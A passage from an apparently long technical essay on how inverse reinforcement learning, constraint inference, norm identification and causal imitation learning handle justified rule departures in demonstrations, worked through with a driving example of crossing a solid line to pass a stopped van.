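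Recording the van solves only part of the problem. The designer could then give the algorithm two candidate constraints, one against crossing at a van and one against crossing on a clear road. The 45 justified crossings would correctly rule out only the first, but the 5 lapses and shortcuts would wrongly rule out the second. The method therefore needs flawless demonstrators as well as a full description of the situation.

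*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain results. A constraint can then forbid only those actions whose chance of leading to a dangerous state exceeds a threshold. The algorithm sets this threshold as low as it can without excluding any demonstration, so it is at least as high as the riskiest choice in the data. If pilots normally accept a 1% chance of entering some state, and one of them accepts 30% because every alternative is worse, the threshold rises to at least 30% for all flights. *How To Not Drive* (2021) builds on a procedure for driving data in which only actions absent from the demonstrations can become constraints, so a prohibited action that appeared even once could never become one.

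Methods that use neural networks usually replace the indicator with a number between 0 and 1, and they fail more gradually. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained several of them on simulated robots with demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. The learned policies broke the constraints more often as that share rose. A method derived from Scobee and Sastry's was the most robust, but it too got much worse at 80%. The violations came from random actions, so the experiment measures the effect of lapses. It did not test justified departures, which would cluster in particular situations.

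### Norms that vanish after one breach

Software agents that join an established group face a similar problem when they have to work out its norms by watching. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method in which the newcomer infers what plan another agent is following, then generates other plans that would have reached the same goal. Actions that agents always take during a task may be obligations, and actions they could have taken but avoided may be prohibited.

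The algorithm starts with a list of every possible obligation and deletes each one that an agent fails to meet. It also keeps a list of actions that are definitely not prohibited, and adds whatever an agent does. Both changes are permanent. If it had been applied to airline crews, it would have deleted the obligation to wait 30 seconds before switching an engine back on, because the first officer on the Hudson flight waited ten seconds.

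To repair this, Oren and Meneguzzi count the evidence. A second version of their algorithm records how often behavior fits each possible norm and how often it conflicts, and keeps the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. On the road with the solid line, 950 approaches fit the prohibition and 50 conflict with it, a ratio of 19, so a threshold of 10 would keep the rule. But the norms in this scheme apply to whole tasks, such as driving from one town to another, and cannot include a condition such as a blocked lane. The agent would therefore stay behind the van too, because the algorithm would treat the crossings as noise instead of being biased by them. Whether the rule is kept also depends on how often vans block the lane. If they blocked 200 of the 1,000 approaches and drivers behaved as before, drivers would cross about 184 times, the ratio would fall to 4.4 and the rule would be dropped.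 Oren and Meneguzzi leave to future work both norms with richer conditions and agents who break a norm because the benefit exceeds the cost.

The repair also needs two counters for every possible norm. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi, Oren and colleagues, calls it "too memory intensive to be practical in any reasonably sized domain". The paper also tests it on simulated agents moving through a network of 35 locations. With a threshold of 0.5, it had inferred about 28 norms by the fifth observation, when the true number was seven, and it rejected every plan that complied with the true norms. This happened even when nearly all the agents obeyed the norms, so violations were not the cause. That threshold is very lenient, since it keeps a norm even when behavior contradicts the norm almost twice as often as it supports it. The test also used norms of a form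 that the older method was not built to express, so it probably understates what a well-tuned threshold could do.

Cranefield and colleagues' own method assumes that agents comply most of the time and otherwise choose freely among their plans, so a breach counts against a norm without ruling it out. With a compliance rate of 99% and two equally attractive plans, one breach divides the odds of a norm by 100 and each compliant choice roughly doubles them, so seven compliant choices outweigh one breach. When 30% of choices ignored the norms, the method still recognized about 85% of compliant plans after 20 observations. An agent using this method can therefore still infer a rule after a single exception, but it learns nothing about when the exception applies.

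### A penalty averaged over two kinds of road

A soft constraint gives each breach a finite penalty, as in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), so one crossing can weaken the rule without abolishing it. The remaining bias is easy to calculate for the road with the solid line. Take a noisily rational model with $\beta$ fixed at 1 and no feature for the van. Its only parameter is a penalty $c$ for crossing, which is the same on every approach:

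$$\log \frac{P(\text{cross})}{P(\text{stay})} = -c$$

The value that makes the data most probable is the logarithm of the number of stays divided by the number of crossings. It changes a good deal with the records that the designer includes:

| Data | Crossings | Stays | Inferred penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 approaches | 50 | 950 | 2.94 |
| Only the 950 approaches without a van | 5 | 945 | 5.24 |
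| All approaches except the 45 justified crossings | 5 | 950 | 5.25 |
| All approaches except the 5 bad crossings | 45 | 950 | 3.05 |

The penalty estimated from the full log is 2.94, but drivers on a clear road behave as if it were 5.24. The model's odds of crossing a clear road are therefore 1 to 19, about ten times the true odds of 1 to 189. A system that samples from the model would cross on one clear approach in 20. One that always takes the best option would cross whenever it could gain more than 2.94. For example, it would cut a bend if doing so were worth 4 on the same scale, whereas a penalty of 5.24 would keep it in its lane.

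The justified departures cause nearly all of the distortion. Removing those 45 crossings restores the penalty almost exactly, while removing the 5 bad ones barely changes it. This is the best argument for treating departures as a source of bias, because a designer who removed every mistake from the log would still get a model that undervalues the rule.

The size of the error also depends on how often vans stop there, which has nothing to do with how much drivers care about the line. With vans on 200 of the 1,000 approaches, the inferred penalty falls to 1.49. If vans blocked more than about 55% of approaches, it would turn negative, implying that drivers enjoy crossing for its own sake. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives a small counterexample of the same kind, in which averaging over a hidden context ranks two rewards in the wrong order. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement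 Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) bounds how much worse than its teacher a learner can do when it observes only some of the relevant features. Methods that infer constraints may be open to a similar error. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) offers the untested hypothesis that, given imperfect demonstrations, its algorithm would learn different constraints that make those demonstrations look optimal.

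### Demonstrating only compliance

If good departures bias what is learned, the obvious remedy is to leave them out of the demonstrations. Experts would demonstrate the rule, and the designer would handle exceptions separately. A written rule might let the car cross into the oncoming lane when that lane is clear and the vehicle ahead has stood still for a minute, or the car might stop and ask a human operator. Engineers can inspect and test a written exception, which is hard to do with one that is part of a learned reward. Leaving departures out would also guard against the risk that misconduct learned in one task will spread to others, as it sometimes does in language models.

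Compliant data are easy to collect under examination conditions, and research on learning constraints usually relies on them. Liu and colleagues normally dropped any run that broke the constraint when they built their benchmark, and added violations only for the test described above. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) count it as an advantage that their method, presented in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, needs no violations, because collecting them can be dangerous. The method generates alternatives close to the expert's recorded behavior that would have earned more reward. Because the expert did not choose these alternatives, the method treats them as examples of what the hidden constraint forbids.

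A less drastic option is to keep the violations and label them. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from groups of demonstrations ranked by a person, so it can allow for breaches of differing severity. But a person who ranks only by whether the rule was obeyed would put the 45 crossings at the van in the same group as the 5 on the clear road.

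The main objection to compliance-only training is that it produces a rigid learner. If the log contains no crossings, no finite penalty fits best, because raising the penalty always makes the data slightly more probable. The soft constraint becomes a hard one, and the car waits behind the van for as long as the van is there. Zhang and colleagues' method could make this worse. A driver who waits behind a van to give a compliant demonstration gives up a large gain. The method would treat that lost gain as evidence that crossing is forbidden there, and so would learn a prohibition where experts make an exception.

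Learned constraints can also be wider than the dangers behind them. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), safe demonstrations reveal a larger set of states than the failures the expert wants to avoid. This set also includes states from which failure is already unavoidable, such as a car that has not yet hit a wall but is going too fast to stop. A constraint learned from heavily loaded trucks would therefore keep a light car further from obstacles than necessary. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a stricter approach that treats any behavior as unsafe unless it is a combination of demonstrated behaviors. They warn that this approach generalizes poorly and may do very badly on new tasks. One answer in their survey is to give the learner a set of plausible constraints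 to choose from, but again someone must think of the right ones beforehand.

Separate rules for exceptions also depend on foresight. Airbus had written the Hudson crew's checklist for a much higher altitude. Asking a human avoids this problem but takes time, which a car behind a van has and the Hudson crew did not. Asking therefore works best where following the rule is safe while the system waits for help, as it usually is on a road but was not on Piper Alpha.

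## The view that departures are signal

The main argument for treating departures as signal is that compliance can show that a rule exists, but only a departure can show what outranks it and how much must be at stake. Suppose an expert driver waits half a minute behind a cyclist because the center line is solid. Keeping to the line is then worth more to her than half a minute, which is a lower limit on the rule's value. If she later crosses a similar line to pass a van that would have held her up for an hour, that sets an upper limit of an hour. A log of pure compliance contains no upper limit, so a soft-constraint learner trained on it is pushed toward an infinite penalty for breaking the rule.

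Trust in the demonstrator's skill makes her crossing strong evidence about vans when the log includes the van, but worsens the bias when the log omits it. Likewise, the Hudson captain's early start of the auxiliary power unit showed, as no number of routine flights could have, that electrical power mattered more than the order of the checklist when time was short.

Engineers can write such priorities down, for instance by ranking traffic rules, or train a system on experts' explanations. Several methods instead try to infer the priorities from behavior.

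### Rules that already contain their exceptions

On one view, a justified departure doesn't break the real rule. In *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*, an essay about personal rules, Said Achmiz discusses someone who has sworn off cookies and then finds what are supposedly the best cookies in the state. Achmiz argues that if eating them is a legitimate exception, the person's actual rule was always "no cookies" together with the criteria for deciding which exceptions are legitimate. He advises people who meet a real exception to discard the old rule at once and adopt a new one that covers the case. If they are unwilling to do that, he says, they should conclude that the exception wasn't very compelling and keep the old rule.

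The actual rule on the road with the solid line might be "do not cross unless a stopped vehicle blocks the lane". The 45 crossings at the van then comply with it, and only the 5 on the clear road break it. A learner that never crosses, or that penalizes every crossing equally, has learned the wrong rule.

Achmiz's argument depends heavily on the word "legitimate". Drivers who habitually cut a certain bend also follow a pattern that an observer could state as a rule, but few people would say that the traffic code really permits cutting the bend. A traffic code also differs from a diet, which people can rewrite for themselves whenever they like, because oncoming drivers rely on the code as written. The argument therefore explains well what a learner should aim for when experts' exceptions are sound, but it does not show that they are.

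### Putting a price on the van

The single-penalty model set the penalty for crossing too low, at 2.94, because it had no feature for the van. The remedy is to add one. Let $v$ be 1 when a van blocks the lane and 0 otherwise, and keep $\beta$ at 1:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{cross} \mid v)}{P(\text{stay} \mid v)} = -c + b\,v$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for crossing and $b$ is the relief, the amount by which a van offsets that penalty. On a clear road only $c$ matters, so its best-fitting value is $\log(945/5) = 5.24$. With a van, the log-odds of crossing are $\log(45/5) = 2.20$, so the relief is $2.20 + 5.24 = 7.44$.

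| Situation | Log-odds of crossing | Predicted rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No van | −5.24 | 0.53% | 5 of 950 (0.53%) |
| Van blocks the lane | −5.24 + 7.44 = 2.20 | 90.0% | 45 of 50 (90.0%) |

The model reproduces both rates, as any model with two free parameters would with only two rates to match. More importantly, the penalty is right again and no longer depends on how often vans stop there. A system that acts on the two-parameter model passes the test for signal whether it samples its actions or always takes the more probable one.

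The weights can also be added together to predict behavior in situations that never occurred in the data, which a table of counts can't do. Suppose the penalty for pulling out in front of oncoming traffic, estimated from other records, is 10. For a van with traffic approaching, the log-odds are $-5.24 + 7.44 - 10 = -7.80$, so the model crosses about 0.04% of the time. This works only if the reasons have additive effects on the log-odds, which the designer has to assume.

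The relief is harder to interpret than the crossing rates because it also depends on how drivers behave on a clear road. The model can estimate a finite penalty for breaking the rule there only because 5 drivers did so without good reason. If 10 had done so, the penalty would have been 4.54 and the relief 6.74, even with no change in how drivers acted at the van. The model would still predict behavior at the van correctly, but the relief of 7.44 doesn't measure only the value of getting past a van.

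### Soft constraints as prices

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* generalizes this kind of fit to whole routes. Its opening question is whether people should break the speed limit in an emergency. The method assumes that the designer already knows how the environment works and what reward the demonstrators would pursue if there were no constraints. It then looks for the penalties that are missing from this known reward:

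$$R^{C} = R^{N} - R^{R}$$

$R^N$ is the known reward, $R^R$ is the sum of the penalties, and $R^C$ is the reward that the demonstrators follow. A penalty can attach to an action, a location or a feature of the situation, such as the color of a square. The algorithm chooses the penalties that make the demonstrated routes most probable under noisy rationality. It raises the penalty on a feature that would appear more often under the current model than in the demonstrations, and lowers the penalty on one that would appear less often.

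The researchers tested the method on simulated nine-by-nine grids in which a straight step lost 4 points, reaching the goal earned 10 and each constraint carried a penalty of 50. For the main tests, they randomly placed six forbidden, six blue and six green squares and generated ten sets of 100 demonstrations. The method almost never inferred a constraint that didn't exist, even from few demonstrations. The researchers did not count missed constraints, because demonstrations may give no evidence of a forbidden square if the demonstrators never go near it. They also tested whether penalties carry over to a new layout. Over 50 random grids, a learner that began with penalties from an earlier grid learned faster and earned more reward than one that started from scratch.

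These results are better evidence about finding constraints than about learning how much gain justifies breaking them. Entering a forbidden square carries a penalty of 50 and each step a penalty of 4, so entering one on purpose is worthwhile only if it saves more than twelve steps, which is rarely possible on such a small grid. In most of the tests, 10% of moves also failed and sent the agent in a random direction, so most breaches in the demonstrations were probably accidents.

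### Soft constraints as budgets

In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, "soft" has a different meaning. The example there is a limit of 3 units of energy. A hard constraint applies the limit to every run, while a soft one applies it to the average, so that some runs may exceed it if others stay below. The expert solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J^{\pi}(r) \quad \text{such that} \quad J^{\pi}(c) \le \beta$$

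where $J^{\pi}(r)$ is the average total reward under policy $\pi$, $J^{\pi}(c)$ is the average total cost, and $\beta$ now stands for the limit. The designer supplies the reward $r$ and fixes $\beta$, and the method learns a single cost function $c$.

The method first finds the most rewarding policy that the current cost function permits. It then raises the cost of the policies found so far, while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit, and repeats. A policy that earns its reward in ways the expert avoided then exceeds that limit, so the next policy has to resemble the expert's more closely. The theoretical version provably ends at the expert's behavior if only one policy achieves the expert's reward, but the practical version is an approximation without that guarantee.

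In two small grid worlds and two pole-balancing tasks, the mean squared error between the learned constraint and the true one was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for two competing neural-network methods. A little randomness in the environment improved the learned constraint, but a lot worsened it. On recordings of German highway traffic, where the true constraint is unknown, the method learned which combinations of speed and distance to the car ahead to avoid. It penalized fewer of the combinations that real drivers had used than the competing methods did.

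A budget for crossings has different effects from a penalty on each crossing when conditions change. Suppose each crossing of the solid line has a cost of 1 and the experts cross at 50 vans in 1,000 approaches, so their average is 0.05 per approach. Assuming that getting past a van brings the largest gain, a planner with that budget would do best to cross only at the vans. On a road without vans, it could use the budget for trivial crossings on one approach in 20. On a road with vans on 200 of 1,000 approaches, it could pass only a quarter of them. The method might avoid both problems by learning a cost near zero for crossings at vans, since its cost function can depend on anything in the recorded situation. However, the paper acknowledges that the method may not recover the true constraint.

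The paper's warning about imperfect experts also applies here. The 5 groundless crossings use up a tenth of the budget, so the learned constraint has to allow for them.

### Rewards that vary with context or intention

A single relief term is enough for a van, but some situations change several priorities at once. An ambulance coming up behind a driver affects the value of keeping to the lane, stopping at a red light and staying off the sidewalk. Contextual inverse reinforcement learning handles this by making the weights of the reward depend on the context $z$:

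$$R_z(s,a) = w(z) \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

The vector $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of an action in a situation, such as whether it crosses a line, and $w(z)$ gives their weights in context $z$. The learner fits the function $w$ to all the demonstrations together, so it can apply what it learns in one context to similar ones, including contexts absent from the data. The van model is the simplest case, with one feature (crossing) whose weight is $-5.24$ in one context and $2.20$ in the other.

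If nobody recorded the context, the learner can instead assume that demonstrators act on one of several intentions, each with its own reward function. The probability of a recorded drive $\xi$ is then a mixture:

$$P(\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\, P(\xi \mid R_k)$$

where $m_k$ is the share of drives with intention $k$. The usual algorithm estimates how likely each drive is to have come from each intention, refits the reward functions with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. In models with switching intentions, the driver can also change intention partway through a drive, with some probability at each step. This fits a driver who follows the road normally, decides to get around a van and then returns to normal driving.

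Suppose drivers cross on 5% of approaches. If the learner were also given that 5% of approaches involved an intention to get past an obstacle, and that drivers with this intention crossed 90% of the time, it could assign each crossing a 90% probability of having that intention behind it. But it can't infer these figures from the crossings alone, because the overall rate would be the same if one driver in 20 always crossed and the rest never did. It needs other evidence from the same drive, such as whether the driver slowed down and signaled first. Even then, it can infer which intentions drivers had but not when to adopt them, so a system still needs some sign of an obstacle, such as a van, before it can act on the right one.

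*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* describes a related system that Noothigattu and colleagues built in 2019 for the video game Pac-Man. It switches between playing for points and following a reward function learned from demonstrations of ethical play. Switching priorities in this way could suspend more rules than an exception requires. For example, a car that switched priorities to pass a stopped van could ignore the speed limit as well as the solid line. According to the paper, the system also cannot extract individual constraints or transfer them to another task.

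### Exceptions as clauses

Logic-based learners can write an exception directly into the rule. Basu, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *EXPLORER*, built an agent for text-based games, including one in which the player tidies a house by putting objects where they belong. A neural network explores the game, and a second module turns the results into readable rules. After earning a reward for putting an apple in the fridge, the agent may learn that apples go there. It then tries a rotten apple, gets no reward and revises the rule:

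- An apple goes in the fridge unless it is abnormal.
- A rotten thing is abnormal.

Here "unless" means that the rule applies whenever the program cannot prove that the object is abnormal, so an apple of unknown condition goes in the fridge. A driving rule of the same form would keep a car in its lane unless the program could prove that something blocked the way. If a sensor missed the van, the car would wait. Once the program has proved that the lane is blocked, however, the rule no longer counts against leaving it, and the designer needs another clause to keep the car from pulling out into traffic.

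In the hardest games, the full agent earned 87% to 95% of the available score with familiar objects, compared with 60% for a purely neural agent. With unfamiliar objects, it earned 78% to 83%, compared with 30%. The neural agent did better in games of medium difficulty. These scores reflect the whole system, including a component that extends rules from apples to other fruit, so they don't show how much the exceptions contributed.

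Neural networks can also learn exceptions without storing them explicitly, though less reliably. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained ten simulated robots to carry out commands such as "push red cube". In one experiment they swapped the meanings of two commands, so that a robot told to "watch magenta pillar" had to go near the green pole, and a robot told to go near the green pole had to watch the magenta pillar. Performance on these exceptions was U-shaped in nine of the ten robots, which had some early success, got worse, and then recovered to a higher level than before. The researchers compare this to children who say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. In all ten robots trained without the swap, performance on the same two commands rose steadily.

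At the end of training, the robots still succeeded less often on the swapped commands than on ordinary commands from training, averaging 51% against 83%. Individual robots ranged from 5% to 90% on the swapped commands. The researchers analyzed one robot's network and found that, when performance dipped partway through training, it represented the swapped commands in the same way as the regular ones and only later separated them. Someone who tested such a system during the dip could conclude that it had treated the exceptions as noise.

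In both studies, the agents learned from their own trials rather than from demonstrations. The agent in the game received no reward when it put the rotten apple in the fridge, and the robots received one only for the correct response to a command. A learner that copies drivers gets no such correction if it crosses at the wrong time. The robots' exceptions were also arbitrary swaps, which probably made them harder to learn than a departure that always coincides with a blocked lane.

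### When people accept cutting in line

The signal view assumes that people make exceptions systematically. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people through Amazon's online labor market and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined waiting at a deli, outside a single bathroom or at airport security, and judged whether various people could skip the line.

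An earlier version of the paper, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), lists all 25 scenarios. In one, a deli customer has dropped a spoon and needs another. Others involve a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, someone about to vomit, and a traveler whose flight leaves in either 20 minutes or three hours. Participants also rated how cutting in line would affect the person doing it and the people at different places in the line, how likely the situation was, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

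Neither a flat ban nor a simple exception could explain the answers. A rule such as "cutting is fine if you don't want the main service" would allow the spoon but not the sandwich order, and would lead to near-unanimous verdicts. Instead, the share of people who approved varied by degrees across the scenarios. Approval fell as the expected harm to others rose, and it was most closely related to answers to the question about everyone doing the same. The benefit to the person cutting had no clear influence. This complicates the idea of a price, because participants seem to have considered mainly the harm to other people, and much less the benefit to the rule-breaker.

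To predict the verdicts, Awad and colleagues designed a three-layer model called a SEP-net, for "scenario, evaluation, preference". The first layer holds the facts of the case, such as the location and the reason for cutting. The second holds the person's ratings of the consequences, and the third holds the verdict, which can depend on the ratings or directly on the facts. The simpler of the model's two versions divides the ratings for each question into four bands and finds the most common verdict in each band for that location and reason. It then combines these results into a final verdict.

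| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SEP-net with lookup tables | 78.7% |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 78.7% |
| SEP-net with support vector machines | 78.3% |
| Random forest | 76.5% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 71.7% |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% |

The paper's abstract describes the model as better than standard methods, but its best version only ties with XGBoost on accuracy. It trains faster, in 22 milliseconds instead of 109, and its structure is easier to inspect. The lookup tables also limit it to the 25 reasons in the study, so it can't evaluate a new reason, as a learner would need to do for a justified departure that nobody had demonstrated.

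The study is still decent evidence that exceptions follow patterns a model can learn from context. But the participants were lay people judging imagined breaches of manners, and they could see the reason for each breach. Logs of experts' departures don't include the reasons.

### Can enough contexts excuse anything?

Critics of the signal view can object that a designer who is free to add contexts can find one to explain every crossing. One of the 5 drivers on the clear road was reading a sign, so the designer could add a relief for signs. With four more such terms, the model would classify no crossing as a mistake.

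One defense is to penalize each extra term. A common standard, the Bayesian information criterion, accepts a new parameter only if it raises the logarithm of the data's probability by more than half the logarithm of the number of records, or about 3.5 for 1,000 approaches. The term for the van raises it by 151. If there were signs on 20 of the clear approaches and one driver crossed at one of them, a term for signs would raise the log probability by only 1.5, and the criterion would reject the term.

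A more specific excuse is harder to exclude. A feature that occurs only once in the log, on an approach where the driver happened to cross, raises the figure by 5.4, which exceeds the penalty. The designer therefore also has to allow for the number of features searched. With 100 candidates, one reasonable correction adds the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, to the penalty. The total of 8.1 excludes the one-off excuse and barely affects the case for the van, but it would also exclude a driver's single justified crossing for an ambulance.

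Basu and colleagues use a cruder safeguard, requiring each exception to cover fewer examples than the rule it modifies. This stops an exception from swallowing the rule, but it doesn't stop a designer from adding many small ones. Achmiz similarly urges people to keep their rules simple, check them from time to time for needless complexity, and make sure they are not gradually relaxing their standards for what counts as an exception.

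All of these defenses work against accidental patterns, but not against a popular shortcut, which drivers take deliberately. If 60% of drivers cut a certain bend, the model will assign that bend a relief of about 5.65, not far below the 7.44 for the van. The pattern will appear in new data too, and with enough approaches it will justify its extra parameter. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same, the question that best matched people's verdicts on line-cutting, might distinguish the two cases, since a road where everyone passes stopped vans carefully is safer than one where everyone cuts the bend. But someone has to answer that question for the learner, because the crossing rates show only what drivers do.

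## Whether the learner can see the reason for a departure

The filter that worked within each situation and the model with a term for the van both needed a log that recorded the van. A fact that justifies a departure is hidden context when the practitioner knew it but the learner's data omit it.

### A clone that cannot see vans

Suppose the log records the road and the car's lane position but not the vans. All 1,000 approaches then count as the same situation, and behavior cloning estimates the probability of crossing as 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Over another 1,000 approaches like these, the clone's behavior depends on how it turns that probability into actions:

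| Driver | Crossings at 50 vans | Crossings on 950 clear approaches | All crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clone that samples its actions | 2.5 | 47.5 | 50 |
| Clone that takes the likeliest action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clone that samples its actions crosses in 5% of all approaches, the same rate as the experts, but nearly always in the wrong place. It crosses on clear roads more than nine times as often as they did, so the departures act as bias. The departures act as noise for the clone that takes the most likely action, which never crosses. Both clones learned the same policy from the same data and differ only in a setting that engineers can change after training. Neither setting lets the clone cross at vans and stay in its lane elsewhere.

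More data would not help, because it would only bring the estimate closer to 5%. The guarantee Foster and colleagues proved for behavior cloning requires a learner that can represent the expert's policy, and a learner that ignores vans cannot.

### When a learner can still match the expert

Missing information does not always ruin imitation. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when it does. In their example, drones film highway traffic from above. They record the speeds and positions of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also watches. A toy version has variables that are either 0 or 1:

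$$L = Z \oplus U, \qquad X = Z \oplus \neg L, \qquad Y = X \oplus Z \oplus L$$

$Z$ is what the drone records, $L$ is the tail light, $U$ is a random influence on the light, $X$ is the driver's action and $Y$ is the reward. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when its two inputs differ, and $\neg$ swaps 0 and 1. The driver always earns 1. But the driver's action simplifies to $\neg U$, which is independent of $Z$, so it looks like a coin toss in the drone's data. A clone that reproduces these frequencies perfectly earns 0.5 on average.

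The general test uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The learner needs a set of variables $W$ that it can observe and that satisfies

$$(Y \perp X \mid W) \ \text{ in } \ \mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$ is the diagram without the arrows that lead out of the action. In words, once the learner knows $W$, the expert's action must carry no further information about the reward except through the action's own effects. If such a set exists, copying the expert's action frequencies given $W$ earns the expert's reward. If none exists, no policy computed from the data is sure to match the expert in every world that fits the diagram, although particular features of the data can sometimes still make it possible.

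A stopped van fails this test when the log omits it, because it affects both what the driver does and how good that action is. A hidden cause that affects only the driver's action is harmless. If some drivers chose between two equally good lanes on a whim, a clone that matched their average frequency for each lane would do as well as they did. Justified departures, however, always have a good reason, and the learner does worse when the log omits it.

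A learner can lack some of the expert's senses if it can reconstruct what the expert knew. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns that an automated car cannot hear. If the horns depend only on the cars in front, behind and to the side, a learner with cameras facing all of them can match the driver. Without the side cameras, every policy scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1. For the same reason, a log that omits the van might be enough if it records a line of cars waiting behind it.

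That paper mainly extends the test to several decisions in a row. Checking each decision separately is not enough. In one example, the expert bases a first action on a hidden fact and a second on an observation that helps only in combination with the first. Each action passes the usual sequential version of the test, but the imitator again earns a reward of 0.5 against the expert's 1. The new test works backward from the last decision and assumes that the imitator, not the expert, makes all the later ones. It also accepts an action that would fail on its own if later actions cancel its effect on the reward. For example, an imitator might steer a car toward the center line without access to the experts' reason for doing so, and do no harm if it always corrects the car's position in time.

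Both tests need somebody to draw the diagram, which requires what *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as qualitative knowledge of how the data came about. An engineer who knows enough to include the van in the diagram usually also knows enough to record it in new demonstrations, so the tests are most useful for logs that already exist.

### Stand-ins for the missing reason

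A learner that cannot see the reason for a departure may rely on something that happens to accompany that reason. Suppose the log omits vans but records the time of day, and all 50 vans stopped during the 200 morning approaches. A clone that samples its actions would then cross in about 23% of morning approaches and 0.5% of the others. It would look better than a clone that crosses in 5% of all approaches, but if the shops moved their deliveries to the afternoon, it would still cross mostly in the morning.

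*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested this kind of failure in simulated mazes. The expert controlling a four-legged robot knew which way it was facing, while the learner had only a compass that a hidden wind disturbed. Four standard methods, including behavior cloning, used the compass. In training, where the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, three of them performed almost equally well with and without it. When the wind pattern changed, all four failed in every trial when they used the compass. The best method that ignored the compass reached the goal 91% of the time in the medium maze and 59% in the large one, close to the expert's 88% and 56%.

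Tagor and colleagues conclude that evaluation under training conditions cannot reveal the problem. Testers of the driving clone should therefore vary the hidden factor on purpose, for example by having the car drive clear roads in the morning. In the mazes, dropping a misleading input worked because the remaining inputs were good enough to navigate by. Dropping the time of day from the driving log would prevent the morning mistake, but the clone would go back to crossing in 5% of all approaches.

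### A car with better sensors than its log

A car may be able to detect vans even though the log it learned from does not record them. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation, in which the learner has to work out which recorded actions belong to which context.

Frequencies alone are sometimes enough to identify the rule drivers followed. If the learner is told that vans blocked 5% of approaches and that drivers crossed in 5%, only one of the four fixed rules that depend only on vans fits. Crossing only at vans would give a rate of 5%, while always crossing would give 100%, never crossing 0%, and crossing only on clear roads 95%. But if vans had blocked half of the approaches, crossing only at vans and crossing only on clear roads would both have given a rate of 50%. Tennenholtz and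 colleagues call the policies that fit the data equally well an ambiguity set. They prove that every policy in the set is optimal for some reward, so the data alone cannot exclude any of them.

The difficulty grows if the learner does not know how common vans were when the log was made. Drivers who cross only at vans, on a road where vans block 5% of approaches, leave the same log as drivers who cross only when the road is clear, where vans block 95%. The learner therefore cannot tell the experts' rule from its opposite. The "catastrophic imitation" theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the frequencies of contexts may have shifted by an unknown amount between the log and the road, that the context does not affect how the recorded situation changes after an action, and that there are at least as many contexts as actions. Under these conditions, two expert policies can produce identical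 data even though each is optimal under its own reward function and the worst possible under the other's.

This is a worst case, and most logs need not mislead a learner so badly. Knowing that vans are rare would be enough to rule out the reversed rule. Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that if the reward does not depend on the context, and every context on the road also occurred in the log, any policy that reproduces the recorded behavior is optimal.

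Which of the two theorems applies to a stopped van depends on what the log records. If the log includes the car's progress along the road, it shows when drivers stop behind a van. The van then changes what happens next, but not the reward for safe progress. If the log contains only lane positions, it doesn't show these stops, and the learner can represent the van only as something that makes crossing good or bad. Recording speed might therefore provide much of the information that recording vans would.

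### Reasons that show up in the history

Some reasons become apparent over time. A car that cannot detect a van directly may detect that nothing ahead has moved for a minute. Giving the learner the history of a drive as well as the current moment can therefore help, but it can also backfire because the history includes the learner's own actions.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a game of five levers, one of which is correct in each round. The expert knows which lever is correct and usually pulls it. The learner does not know, but after each pull it receives a signal, sometimes false, of whether that lever was correct. It could eventually find the correct lever by trying them.

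An off-policy method, such as behavior cloning, learns only from recordings of the expert. In those recordings every past pull is a clue, because the expert knew the answer. If $c$ is the correct lever, $a_i$ the $i$-th pull and $o_i$ the signal that followed, the learner's belief after a history $h$ is

$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h) \propto p(c) \prod_i \pi^E(a_i \mid c)\, P(o_i \mid a_i, c)$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy. This is wrong once the learner does the pulling, because its own guesses are not clues. The correct belief leaves out the expert's policy:

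$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h) \propto p(c) \prod_i P(o_i \mid a_i, c)$$

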